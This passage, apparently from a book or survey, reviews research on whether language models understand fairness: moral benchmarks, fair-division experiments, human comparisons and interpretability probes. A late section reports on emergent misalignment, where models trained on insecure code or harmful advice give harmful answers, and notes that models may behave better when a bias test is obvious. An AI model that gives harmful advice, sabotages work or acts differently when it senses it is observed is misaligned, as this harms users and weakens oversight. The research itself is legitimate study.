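Suppose a model calls a division unjust 80% of the time when the story includes an agreement about how to divide. If it judges the same story twice, its verdicts will differ in 32% of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If they also differ in 32% of pairs after a rewording, there is no sign that the wording matters. But if the model calls the division unjust only 10% of the time when the agreement is removed, the verdicts on the two versions will differ in 74% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). It is therefore useful to compare the effects of relevant and irrelevant changes, with plain repetition as the baseline.

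Wording and order also sway people's moral judgments, so a model that shares this weakness may still have the concept of justice. But it matters which verdicts change. Someone torn between the agreement to go by weight and Ben's need for medicine might answer differently depending on which the question mentions first, and still understand both considerations. If relabelling the options led a model to approve of Ana cheating Ben, it would be much harder to believe that the model had based its verdict on the relevant reasons.

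### What most studies measured

Few researchers had tested models in these ways. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers from between 2020 and mid-2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, the method also used to score ETHICS and Delphi. Only 28 checked whether a model judged similar cases consistently, and three tested whether it could tell when it needed more information.

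Snoswell and colleagues object most strongly to ready-made test cases. Someone who writes "Ana and Ben agreed on halves, but Ana kept 60 euros" has already picked out the facts that matter and left out the rest. Snoswell and colleagues call the ability to pick out such facts moral sensitivity, and think that writers of test cases do 99% of this work for the model. By their count, only one of the 69 papers gave models an unfiltered stream of events.

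They also want researchers to ask whether a system is reasonable, instead of treating most moral questions as having one correct answer. A reasonable system gives verdicts within the range that reasonable people accept, can justify them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. This partly avoids the objection that benchmark designers assume which answers are correct. A model could pass by giving Ben either 30 or 40 euros when he needs medicine, provided it can defend the choice and makes it again in a similar case. Somebody still has to decide which verdicts are reasonable, but people can agree about that more easily than about which verdict is best.

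### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested moral sensitivity directly by asking models and people to list the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, say why each matters, reach a conclusion and name any further information they would want. These tasks overlap with the abilities that Hills thinks understanding requires, especially the ability to explain a verdict.

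The first experiment used 12 short cases from published collections. Six models and 22 people without philosophical training answered them. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. The questions used the word "participants" for both the people and the models that wrote the answers.

For the second experiment, the researchers started with unpublished stories, which no model could have seen in training. They removed morally loaded language so that the wording did not indicate which facts mattered, and the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones. Professional philosophers also answered these cases, and 586 people compared the answers.

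Kilov and colleagues analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every source of answers a skill score. If β is a model's score minus the lay people's score, the chance that a reader prefers the model's answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β)

The table applies this formula to their results for identifying relevant features. A dash means the difference from lay people was not statistically significant.

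| Model | Preferred to lay people, published cases (%) | Preferred to lay people, new cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 56 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Four models did better than lay people on the published cases, but on the new ones none did better and three did worse. The differences are moderate, though Kilov and colleagues call the reversal striking. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did worst, would still do better in about four out of ten comparisons with lay people. On later steps, no model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons for the features it had listed or in drawing conclusions from them.

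Every case was in writing, so poor vision cannot explain these failures, though it could explain why models misjudged pictures. But the new cases were less familiar than those in the other experiment, used more neutral language and contained more distracting detail. The study does not show which of these differences hurt the models.

Kilov and colleagues first released the study in June 2025, and developers have since replaced all six models it tested. Lazar, a co-author, based his more favourable assessment on later systems. The study still shows that success with ready-made cases does not guarantee success with messier ones.

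### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) scores the reasoning a model writes to reach its verdict. The June 2026 version contains 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for grading that reasoning. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma and weighted each one from −3 to +3. For the orchard, an expert might give +2 to "notes that Ben agreed to go by weight before he knew he needed medicine" and −3 to "advises Ana to hide some of the money". A second expert reviewed every list, and another language model checked which criteria each piece of reasoning met.

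The table shows the percentage of criteria that several 2025 models' reasoning satisfied. A model satisfies a negatively weighted criterion by avoiding what the criterion describes.

| Model | Identifies considerations | Clear process | Logical process | Helpful outcome | Harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 82.5 |
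| GPT-5 (high) | 55.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| Average of 14 models | 52.7 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

"Logical process" covers how a model combines considerations, for example by explaining why Ben's need should or should not outweigh the agreement. Models did worst on this and best at avoiding harmful advice. The scoring partly explains the gap, since a model that says very little can still avoid harmful advice but gets no credit for explaining a trade-off.

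The ranking of models also has limits as a comparison. Chiu and colleagues graded the intermediate reasoning, which open models such as Qwen3 show in full, while companies with closed models often show only a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low scores may therefore partly reflect what Google chose to display. Longer reasoning also has more chances to meet a criterion, which may be why smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families where a smaller one had led.

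The criteria themselves were tested by asking experts to write good answers of about 500 words that argued for opposite conclusions. These answers scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, where 1 is perfect, and the difference was not statistically significant. The benchmark therefore does not seem to reward one side of a dilemma. The results also give a human baseline, and show that skilled people leave out or contradict much of what other experts put on their lists. These scores are weighted and so not directly comparable with the percentages in the table, but they make an average near 50% look much less like failure.

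### Stated reasons and actual reasons

A model may give good reasons for a verdict it reached in some other way. It may mention agreements, needs and faults because good answers usually mention them. Snoswell and colleagues found that 33 of the 69 papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none tested whether the reasons given had produced those verdicts.

There is some evidence that the reasons a model gives for a moral verdict can differ from the reasons that produced it. MINT Lab describes a 2025 study by Samway and colleagues, who gave more than 50 models 640 versions of the trolley problem. Models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer they had already given. If a model's reasons depend on whether it states them before or after the verdict, at least some of those reasons did not produce the verdict,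 though people also invent justifications after the fact.

Researchers can test a model's stated reason directly by changing the facts it depends on. If the model's output calls Ana's 60 euros unjust because of the agreement, they can remove the agreement from the story and ask again. They can also put a similar agreement into a story about a shared parking space, as Hills's list of abilities suggests. If the verdict stays the same in the first story, or the agreement has no effect in the second, the stated reason did not guide the verdict. Researchers can also look for the basis of a verdict in the network's internal activity.

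### Dividing goods

Experiments on fair division come closest to testing justice itself, because the model must decide how to share things among people who value them differently. Economists and computer scientists have defined several standards of fairness for such cases, and these often conflict. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with three goods and two people. In the orchard, Ana might value a ladder at 45 euros, a basket at 20 and a cart at 35, while Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

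| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana and Ben | What favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | Ladder | 35 and 35 | Both do equally well |
| Ladder | Basket | 45 and 40 | Neither prefers the other's share |
| Ladder | Basket and cart | 45 and 65 | The worse-off person does as well as possible |
| Ladder and cart | Basket | 80 and 40 | The total is as large as possible |

The first two divisions leave one item unused. Every way of handing out all three items would make either Ana or Ben prefer the other's share, so they can avoid envy only by leaving something unused.

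Hosseini and Khanna gave problems of this kind to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3, and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study. People often chose divisions that made everyone do about equally well. The models rarely did, unless the division also avoided envy. But when given a list of possible divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the most equal one. Those two models could evidently recognise and prefer an equal division. They may have failed to produce one because searching through all the possibilities takes a lot of calculation. If so, a test that only asked for a solution would have made that difficulty look like a different view of fairness. All four models are now old, and newer ones are far better at calculation.

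In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put more recent models in the position of someone who receives a share. Each model answered the same questions, in the same order, as 150 people had. In one question, four pirates divide ten items worth $236 in total to the participant, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 and must say whether this is acceptable. The share is proportional, meaning that it is worth at least an equal fraction of the whole, in this case $59. The participant would still envy another pirate who got the diamond, the stone bust and the radio, which are worth $101 to her. Without the diamond, that share would be worth only $63 to her, less than her own, so the division would satisfy a weaker standard, which allows envy only if removing a single item from the other person's share would end it.

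Models gave the same answer as the matched person between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, scored 60.9%, while the small Phi-4-14B scored highest, at 67.4%. These scores are better than they look, because people often disagree with one another. If three quarters of people accept a share, two people chosen at random will give the same answer only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Even a system that always gave the majority's answer would match an individual only 75% of the time.

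Han and colleagues therefore also compared each model's most common answer to a question with people's most common answer. The two matched on 68.3% of questions for GPT-5.6-Terra, the newer model, and 81.9% for Phi-4-14B. But only about four people answered each question, and four others might have answered differently.

The models applied stricter standards than people did. They were more likely to accept divisions that left no one envious, and their approval fell sharply for divisions that met only the weaker standards. They almost never accepted a swap of shares that helped another pirate at their own expense, whereas people sometimes did. These differences persisted when siblings or refugees replaced the pirates.

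None of this shows that the models misunderstand fairness. Someone who insists on a share that leaves no envy is using a recognised standard, and refusing to make a sacrifice is a matter of generosity or motivation. It is more troubling that, in the written reasoning of three of the models, the standard depended mainly on the question. They usually compared a share with an equal fraction or checked for envy when asked whether it was acceptable, but their reasoning was about their own gain when they were asked whether they wanted to swap. However, these are different questions, and people's judgments in such experiments also depend on the framing. The study also leaves out need and merit, which would matter in the orchard.

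### Desert and impartiality

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested need, desert and impartiality together. Lukk wrote requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, varying the cause of the problem and the person's name, which suggested race and gender and should make no difference. One person cannot pay the rent after being laid off, another because he quit in the hope of finding something better, and a third because he lost his job through drinking. In another version, the third person has started treatment and has been sober for over 30 days. Fourteen models rated the requests one at a time, ranked them, or divided $10,000 among several people.

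The cause had a much greater effect than the name, about ten times as great in some comparisons. Like people in surveys, the models gave more to those who were not to blame for their situation. They therefore distinguished between a fact that many people consider relevant to what someone deserves and one that almost nobody does. Lukk leaves open whether models should copy people's views about blame. Someone who thinks that aid should depend only on need would call the models' sensitivity to drinking a mistake. The models could also have acquired this attitude by imitation, since it is common in the text they learn from.

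The effect of names depended on how Lukk presented the requests. When the requests in a prompt differed only in the names, models overwhelmingly divided the money equally, and the average gap between racial groups was $36. When each request also told a different story, which made the comparison less obvious, the gap rose to $121. Four people were sharing $10,000, so these gaps were about 1.4% and 4.8% of an equal $2,500 share. Models favoured ethnic minorities when rating one person at a time, but ranked some minority groups lower when comparing people side by side.

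One explanation is that models detect an obvious test of bias and behave well during it. Another is that identical requests make it clear that equal treatment means equal amounts, while requests that tell different stories leave room for small biases that neither people nor the model detect. People would also find it harder to be impartial when the stories differ. In either case, a test that openly changes one irrelevant detail will make a model look more impartial than it is in ordinary use, where two people's requests are rarely identical.

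### General values and particular verdicts

Someone who says fairness matters a great deal should also object to unfair acts. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes and colleagues tested whether models were consistent in this way, using one questionnaire about general values and another about concrete acts. According to MINT Lab's summary, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered each questionnaire about as coherently as people did. But the models' general values explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgments of acts, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

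The study is now mainly of historical interest because both models are several generations old. Even when it was published, its title was harsher than its evidence justified, since people's professed values also did not explain most of their verdicts. People and models can mean many things when they agree that "fairness matters", and their verdicts on concrete cases are usually better evidence of what they understand by it.

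Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate how wrong 116 acts were, from 0 to 4, and compared the ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The acts included copying a classmate's answers in an exam and joking with competitors about one's own company's bad year. On average, models judged unfairness, cruelty and restrictions on freedom more severely than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less severely. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

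This drift, which Kirgis calls possibly concerning, does not show that more capable models understand morality less well. They rated unfairness as more serious, and a person whose ratings differed from the American average in this direction would simply have more liberal views. Kirgis suggests that acts of loyalty often conflict with honesty, which developers train models to value. A model could also move away from average opinion by correcting a common mistake or by acquiring a new bias, and its distance from the average does not show which happened.

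The trend of capable models drifting away from people is uncertain. Kirgis had only one human sample and measured distance on a chart that reduces the ratings to two dimensions. MINT Lab also describes a study of 52 models in which larger ones were closer to people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare, so the trend may depend on the subject.

### What a fair comparison requires

Several of these studies compare models with people, and small design decisions can favour either side. Kilov and colleagues used each model's first answer to each case but chose the best human answer from several. For each new case, they had about five answers from lay people and three from philosophers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of five will on average lie 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three 0.85. The models were therefore compared with lay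 answers that were much better than typical, and the selection helped the lay people slightly more than the philosophers. The researchers selected the best answers because some participants had written only a word or two. But paid volunteers who write so little may understand more than they bother to say, which also complicates any comparison of this kind.

A fair comparison would give people and models the same cases in the same format, and select answers from both in the same way or not at all. It would report how often people agree with one another, and how often a person or a model gives the same answer twice. When researchers change one detail of a case, people should see both versions side by side only if the model does too. The cases should be new to both the people and the models. Han and colleagues came closest to this by matching each model to individual people question by question.

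The comparison also has to use current models. None of these studies included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so their scores, even GPT-5.6-Terra's 60.9%, do not measure the best models of December 2026.

### Blind comparisons

In a blind comparison, readers judge moral justifications without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them, so that they don't mark an answer down because it came from a machine, or up because they expect machines to be impartial. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that readers rated a language model's justifications more highly than people's. The model's advantage was greater when the act was morally wrong than when it only broke a convention. But when asked to guess the source, readers could often tell which answers came from the model, so the comparison was not fully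 blind. The people who wrote the human answers had no special training in ethics, and Aharoni and colleagues suggest that philosophers would be harder to beat.

Other researchers compared a model's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist column in the New York Times. May says many ordinary people preferred the model's ethical reasoning to the column's. One of the researchers, Christian Terwiesch, told Scientific American that it is hard to separate the appeal of such advice from how the model delivers it. People may prefer a clear, patient and well-organised answer even if its reasons are no better. Kilov and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the human answers, or people rewrite the model's, so that all the answers have the same style.

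Even when answers share the same style, readers can judge only the text. Their preference is good evidence that a model can write a justification that people find convincing, which is part of what Hills requires. It does not show that the stated reasons produced the verdict, or that the model would apply them again. Readers can also share a mistake. If most of them think that someone who drinks deserves no help with the rent, they will prefer the answer that reflects that view. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, readers did not prefer the philosophers' answers to lay people's. Perhaps the lay answers were as good, or perhaps readers without training could not see what was better about the philosophers'.

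Readers would learn more from blind comparisons if they saw how each writer handled a series of related cases. In one, Ana and Ben agree to equal shares. In another, Ana threatens Ben to make him agree. In a third, they agree freely, but Ben stays in bed all day. Readers could then judge whether the writer's reasons for the first verdict also explain the later ones, which they cannot do from a single polished answer.

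## How models represent fairness and other moral concepts internally

Verdicts alone cannot establish moral competence, because two models could give the same verdict on every division of the orchard money that anyone has tried and still work differently. One might compare the division with what Ana and Ben agreed, while the other responds to phrases such as "but Ana kept". Their verdicts would differ only if such a phrase appeared without a broken agreement, or an agreement was broken without such a phrase, and a tester might never think to try either case.

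Researchers who have a network's parameters can examine it more directly. They can record the numbers it computes while it processes a story about the orchard and look for information about fairness in them. They can then change some of those numbers to test whether that information affects the verdict.

### From recorded activity to a changed verdict

After each layer, a language model has a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each token. Researchers call this list the hidden state, or activity, and write it as h. Suppose for simplicity that h has only two numbers, and a researcher records it at the end of each of four stories that people have labelled.

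| Story | People's label | h | w·h + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agreed on halves and each gets 45 euros | fair | (3, 1) | 1.5 |
| They go by weight and get 60 and 30 | fair | (3, 3) | 3.5 |
| They agreed on halves and Ana keeps 60 | unfair | (1, 0) | −3.5 |
| They go by weight, but Ana hid the ladder | unfair | (1, 2) | −1.5 |

She now wants a linear probe, a formula w·h + b whose weights w and constant b make it positive for fair cases and negative for unfair ones. She could fit it by gradual training, like the orchard classifier, but it is quicker to subtract the average activity for the unfair stories, (1, 1), from the average for the fair ones, (3, 2). This makes w equal to (2, 1). Setting b to −5.5 puts the boundary halfway between the averages and gives the scores in the last column.

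The probe also has to work on new stories. If h is (2, 3) for a story in which Ana divides money into two piles and Ben chooses first, the score is 4 + 3 − 5.5 = 1.5, which is correctly positive. If h is (2, 1) for a story in which Ana leaves out the crates under the tarpaulin, the score is −0.5, which is correctly negative.

The fairness probe's weights w also define a direction in the space of possible activity. The researcher can measure how similar this direction is to another probe's by calculating the cosine of the angle between them. If the fairness probe had the direction (2, 1) and a probe for honesty had the direction (1, 2), the cosine would be (2 + 2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8, so the two directions would be similar. A probe for the past tense with the direction (−1, 2) would have a cosine of 0 with the fairness probe.

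Finally, she can steer the model by adding some of w to its activity while it runs. Adding half of w to (2, 1) gives (3, 1.5), and the probe's score rises from −0.5 to 2. Adding w always raises the score, so she has to check whether the model now answers "fair". Suppose its later layers depend only on the first number minus twice the second. This difference is 0 both before the change (2 − 2) and after it (3 − 3), so the answer stays the same however much of w she adds. The probe would then have found information that the model does not use.

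### Five moral values in 14 models

Researchers were looking for moral directions before chatbots became common. In 2022 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that models' internal representations of actions partly match people's views of right and wrong. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for separate directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five values that Skorski and Landowska's models had to recognise in text. It studied seven pairs of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One model in each pair had learned only to predict text, and the other had also learned to follow instructions.

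For each value, researchers collected more than 200 one-sentence scenes of somebody violating it. They subtracted the model's average activity on scenes that only break a social convention, so that the resulting direction would not just mark bad behaviour in general. Then they tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

All five directions separated the labelled posts from the comparison posts in all seven models that had learned only to predict text, but the separation was modest. In the median model, a random post about authority scored higher than a random comparison post about 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty did so about 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. These figures are somewhat too high because they come from the layer that separated the posts best. The fairness direction was also unstable in three of the four Llama models, where posts about fairness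 scored lower than the comparison posts in some layers.

These results bear on Lazar's question of whether later training adds moral knowledge or draws out what a model has already learned. The models contained some information about all five values before that training. Instruction training then changed the existing directions, strengthening the one for care in Llama-3.1-8B and weakening all five in Qwen2.5-7B.

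Yu and colleagues also steered the models while they answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and value, agreement with the value rose and fell almost in proportion to how much of the direction the researchers added. They never changed the activity by more than 20% of its usual size, and accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. This is better evidence than the probes alone that the directions affect the models' answers. However, the researchers again chose the layer that responded best, and the questionnaire covers general values, which may be a poor guide to a model's verdicts on particular acts.

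They also did not report how far random directions would have moved the answers, which matters because almost any large change to a network's activations can alter its output. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) made this comparison for a direction that separates reasoning about rules from reasoning about consequences. Steering a Qwen model along that direction shifted the answer score by 1.715 on average, while two random directions shifted it by 0.778 and 0.640. More than a third of the effect could therefore have come from changing the activations in any direction.

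A direction can also reflect a topic or vocabulary that often appears alongside a value. Yu and colleagues found the features closest to each direction using sparse autoencoders, the tool Chlapanis and colleagues had used to look for grounding-related features. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the features closest to fairness responds to passages about laws and court decisions. Another responds to passages that grade the quality of scientific studies, which have little to do with whether Ana cheated Ben.

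### What the moral directions share

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked how such directions are related. If the cosines between them were all near 1, the model would have a single detector for moral content. Cosines near 0 would mean that its representations of the values had nothing in common. Intermediate cosines would suggest distinct concepts with a shared part.

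The study used three open models from the research institute Ai2, the smallest with about 1.5 billion parameters. It covered the same five values plus liberty, with 40 pairs of sentences for each. Each pair matched a sentence with moral content to a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. In the smallest model, every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer. But a probe with 2,048 weights can fit almost any labelling of the 64 sentences used to train it, so only the 16 held-out sentences test it. A probe with a true accuracy of about 79% could still get all 16 right.

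The average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. To check whether any six concepts would give a similar result, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine between these directions was 0.013. The moral directions therefore have something in common that these non-moral ones lack.

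The choice of neutral sentences strongly affected how similar the probes appeared. When all six non-moral probes used the same neutral sentences, their average cosine similarity rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral probes. Much of that similarity came from the contrast with the one neutral set. A study without matched sentences could easily have mistaken it for a shared moral concept.

The shared part might be emotional rather than moral, because sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also upsetting. Sentiment was one of the six non-moral concepts, but one emotional concept is not enough to show what several would have in common. Reblitz-Richardson says the right comparison would be with a set of emotionally charged but non-moral concepts, but did not run it.

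Psychologists who developed the theory behind these values usually group fairness with care and liberty, which protect individuals, and separate these from loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind communities. The models showed no sign of this grouping. In one middle layer of the smallest model, fairness had a cosine similarity of 0.29 with both loyalty and authority, 0.26 with care and 0.24 with liberty. Yu and colleagues likewise found fairness closer to authority than to care in 12 of their 14 models. This may be because text about fairness often mentions rules, courts and officials.

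However, Reblitz-Richardson's statistical test could not have confirmed the grouping, because six values can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if the predicted grouping had fitted best, the probability of that happening by chance would have been one in ten, above the usual threshold of one in twenty. The paper states that the test was underpowered and that its result is a lack of evidence for the grouping, not evidence against it.

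### Dilemmas

The same study examined 300 short dilemmas in which two values conflict. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the 15 pairs of values and calculated how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane defined by the two values' own directions. At the best layer for each pair, the average was 11.8%, compared with 4.4% for planes defined by two other values. The two values in a dilemma contributed about equally.

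A model's activity on a dilemma about care and authority is therefore related to both values. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model represents the tension between them, rather than a decision already made, because about 88% of the direction lies outside the plane. But the dilemmas were brief stories and the other sentences were plain statements, and the paper finds that this difference in style accounts for much of the separation between them. Some of the rest is probably noise, because each probe was trained on only 16 pairs. To show that a model represents the tension, researchers would have to compare stories in which care and authority favour opposing acts with equally long stories in which they favour the same one.

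Removing or adding a value's direction affected what one of the models wrote about that value. Reblitz-Richardson calls these checks preliminary because they didn't include random directions for comparison and the largest effects came from unnaturally strong interventions. The main results show where information about values can be read in the model, but they don't show that the model relies on it.

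### Moral judgment or any judgment

A network might judge moral cases with the same machinery it uses to distinguish good from bad in general, without any machinery specific to morality. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested this possibility in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, using 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other, and kept 227 after five people checked them. Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differ in etiquette, prudence, taste or the use of evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party. The rest describe things that are good or bad without judging anyone's conduct.

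The researchers focused on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran a model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output on the better phrase, and measured how much the verdict changed. They had already identified ten heads in each model with a large effect on moral verdicts. If these heads were specific to morality, they should account for a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is".

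The heads also mattered for other material. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing the heads' output reduced the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% when the output of ten random heads was removed. Liga and colleagues also calculated a direction from the non-moral norms alone, and adding it raised the models' evaluations of moral phrases too.

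Many features that seemed to represent moral concepts responded mostly to the word "morally". When phrases ended in "is morally", these features were 70% to 99% as active for nonmoral subjects, such as a harvest, as for moral ones. Without "morally", they were barely active even for moral phrases. A researcher who tested only moral sentences could have mistaken these features for representations of a moral concept.

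The models nevertheless had information about which standard applied. When prompted to complete "is a matter of", they favoured the same standard as the human annotators for 81% to 92% of the phrases. A probe trained on other phrases could also pick out the moral phrase in 90% of pairs that differed only in who would suffer. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while failing to fasten your own is mainly imprudent.

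The information about the standard had little effect on the verdicts. A probe could identify the standard 83% of the time from the output of the ten important heads, but it did equally well with ten random heads. In seven of the eight models tested, removing a direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and weakened other verdicts less or not at all.

The models have one system for evaluation and separate information about what kind of matter is at stake. This looks similar to the view McDowell opposed, on which people who call an act cruel first detect a feature and then evaluate it. But the evidence comes from short phrases and fairly small models, and it concerns moral standards as a group, not fairness in particular. A shared system for evaluation also does not count against understanding, since people may use one general capacity to judge theft, rudeness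 and bad workmanship and still know the difference between them.

### When one kind of bad behaviour spreads

Training models to behave badly provides another kind of evidence. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to give answers containing insecure computer code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not occur when models were trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational material.

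The educational version is the most informative part of the experiment because the purpose of the code made a difference, which suggests that insecure code alone did not cause the change. The models seem to have learned something closer to "give people harmful things without telling them", and then applied it elsewhere. One explanation is that they have a general concept of bad conduct that covers both sabotaged code and cruel advice, and that training on one kind makes them more inclined towards all of it.

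Later studies found the same effect with training data other than code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how strongly the head pushed the model's activity towards misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. If the top fives were random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be less than one in a thousand.

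They then replaced the outputs of each copy's five highest-ranked heads with the outputs those heads would have produced before the harmful training. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

| Harmful training | No heads replaced (%) | Top five replaced (%) | Random heads replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
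| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The three kinds of training therefore changed behaviour partly through the same components. But the experiment used only nine questions, and all three copies came from the same model, whose most influential heads many kinds of training may easily alter.

A shared mechanism could be a representation of character rather than a concept of badness. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces emergent misalignment to features that represent kinds of character, especially a "toxic persona". On this account, harmful training makes the model continue text as a villain would, and villains in stories lie, threaten and sabotage. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona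 Features*, 2026). Strengthening a single feature made a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

The two explanations are compatible. To write a convincing villain in new situations, a model has to predict which acts would be villainous, and a concept of wrongdoing would help. But it might instead have learned which acts usually occur together in stories about villains. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the spread of misalignment also varies between questions, and that a model's activity on a question before the harmful training partly predicts how badly it will answer afterwards. A single switch from good to bad would not explain this variation without further assumptions.

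Misalignment can even spread through data that contain nothing bad. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model trained on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. After the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, a second model trained on the rest could become misaligned too. The second model can't have worked out from the numbers that someone was doing wrong. So the spread of bad behaviour does not by itself show that a model recognised its training examples as bad, although the comparison with educational code suggests that such recognition sometimes plays a part.

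Emergent misalignment also concerns models' behavior, whereas a concept of fairness should show in their judgments. Researchers could ask a misaligned model whether Ana may keep 60 euros after agreeing to split the money equally. If the model still condemned this for the right reason but advised Ana to do it, its conduct would have changed but its concept of fairness would be intact, like that of a person who knows what is fair and doesn't care. If its judgments changed too, researchers could ask it how a fair person would answer, to check whether it was merely answering as a villain would.

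### Results that would decide between the readings

A direction that separates fair from unfair stories can be read in at least four ways, and each predicts something different about the orchard.

| What the direction might be | A result in favour | A result against |
|---|---|---|
| A marker of vocabulary | The probe fails once the stories contain no words such as "fair" or "cheat" | It separates stories in which Ana keeps 60 euros and only the earlier agreement differs |
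| Information the model does not use | Removing the direction changes verdicts no more than removing a random one | Removing it changes verdicts on fairness far more |
| A general sense of good and bad | Removing it weakens verdicts on unfairness, rudeness and ugliness equally | It weakens verdicts on unfairness and hardly affects the others |
| A concept of fairness | A direction found in stories about money also guides verdicts on turns, trials and punishments | It works only for money |

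The studies so far provide some evidence for the first and third readings and against the second. Liga and colleagues found features that track a word and heads that are used in every kind of evaluation, and several steering experiments show that directions can influence answers. None of these studies ran the last test. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) proposes a useful additional step, subtracting the effect of a direction that represents favourable but non-moral events, so that whatever remains is less likely to be a general response to pleasant events.

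A model might represent fairness without using a single direction for it, for example by combining an agreement, a need and a fault differently in each case. A linear probe could then fail even though the model represents fairness. The studies of moral directions and attention heads used open models, because researchers need access to a model's internal activity, and none of these models had more than 70 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 may be organised differently.

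Tracing a reason would reveal more about understanding in Hills's sense than finding a direction for the verdict. A researcher could record the activity that represents the agreement in one story and copy it into another in which Ana and Ben agreed on nothing. If the model then classified Ana's 60 euros as unjust, cited an agreement and calculated that she owed Ben 15 euros, its verdict would depend on the consideration that makes such a division unjust. If only the verdict changed, the copied activity might do little more than make the model more likely to answer "unjust". The same test with the parking space would show whether the reason carries over to a new subject.

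Someone who thinks understanding requires a body, a life or a stake in the outcome could accept all these results and still deny that the model understands. A direction that guides verdicts is not itself a reason to think that anything matters to the system. But researchers can test a weaker requirement, that judging something unjust should affect how the system acts. They could let an agent divide the 90 euros while they strengthen or weaken the direction that controls its verdicts. If the agent called the division unjust more often but still paid Ben the same amount, the direction would be affecting its written verdicts without changing how it divides the money.
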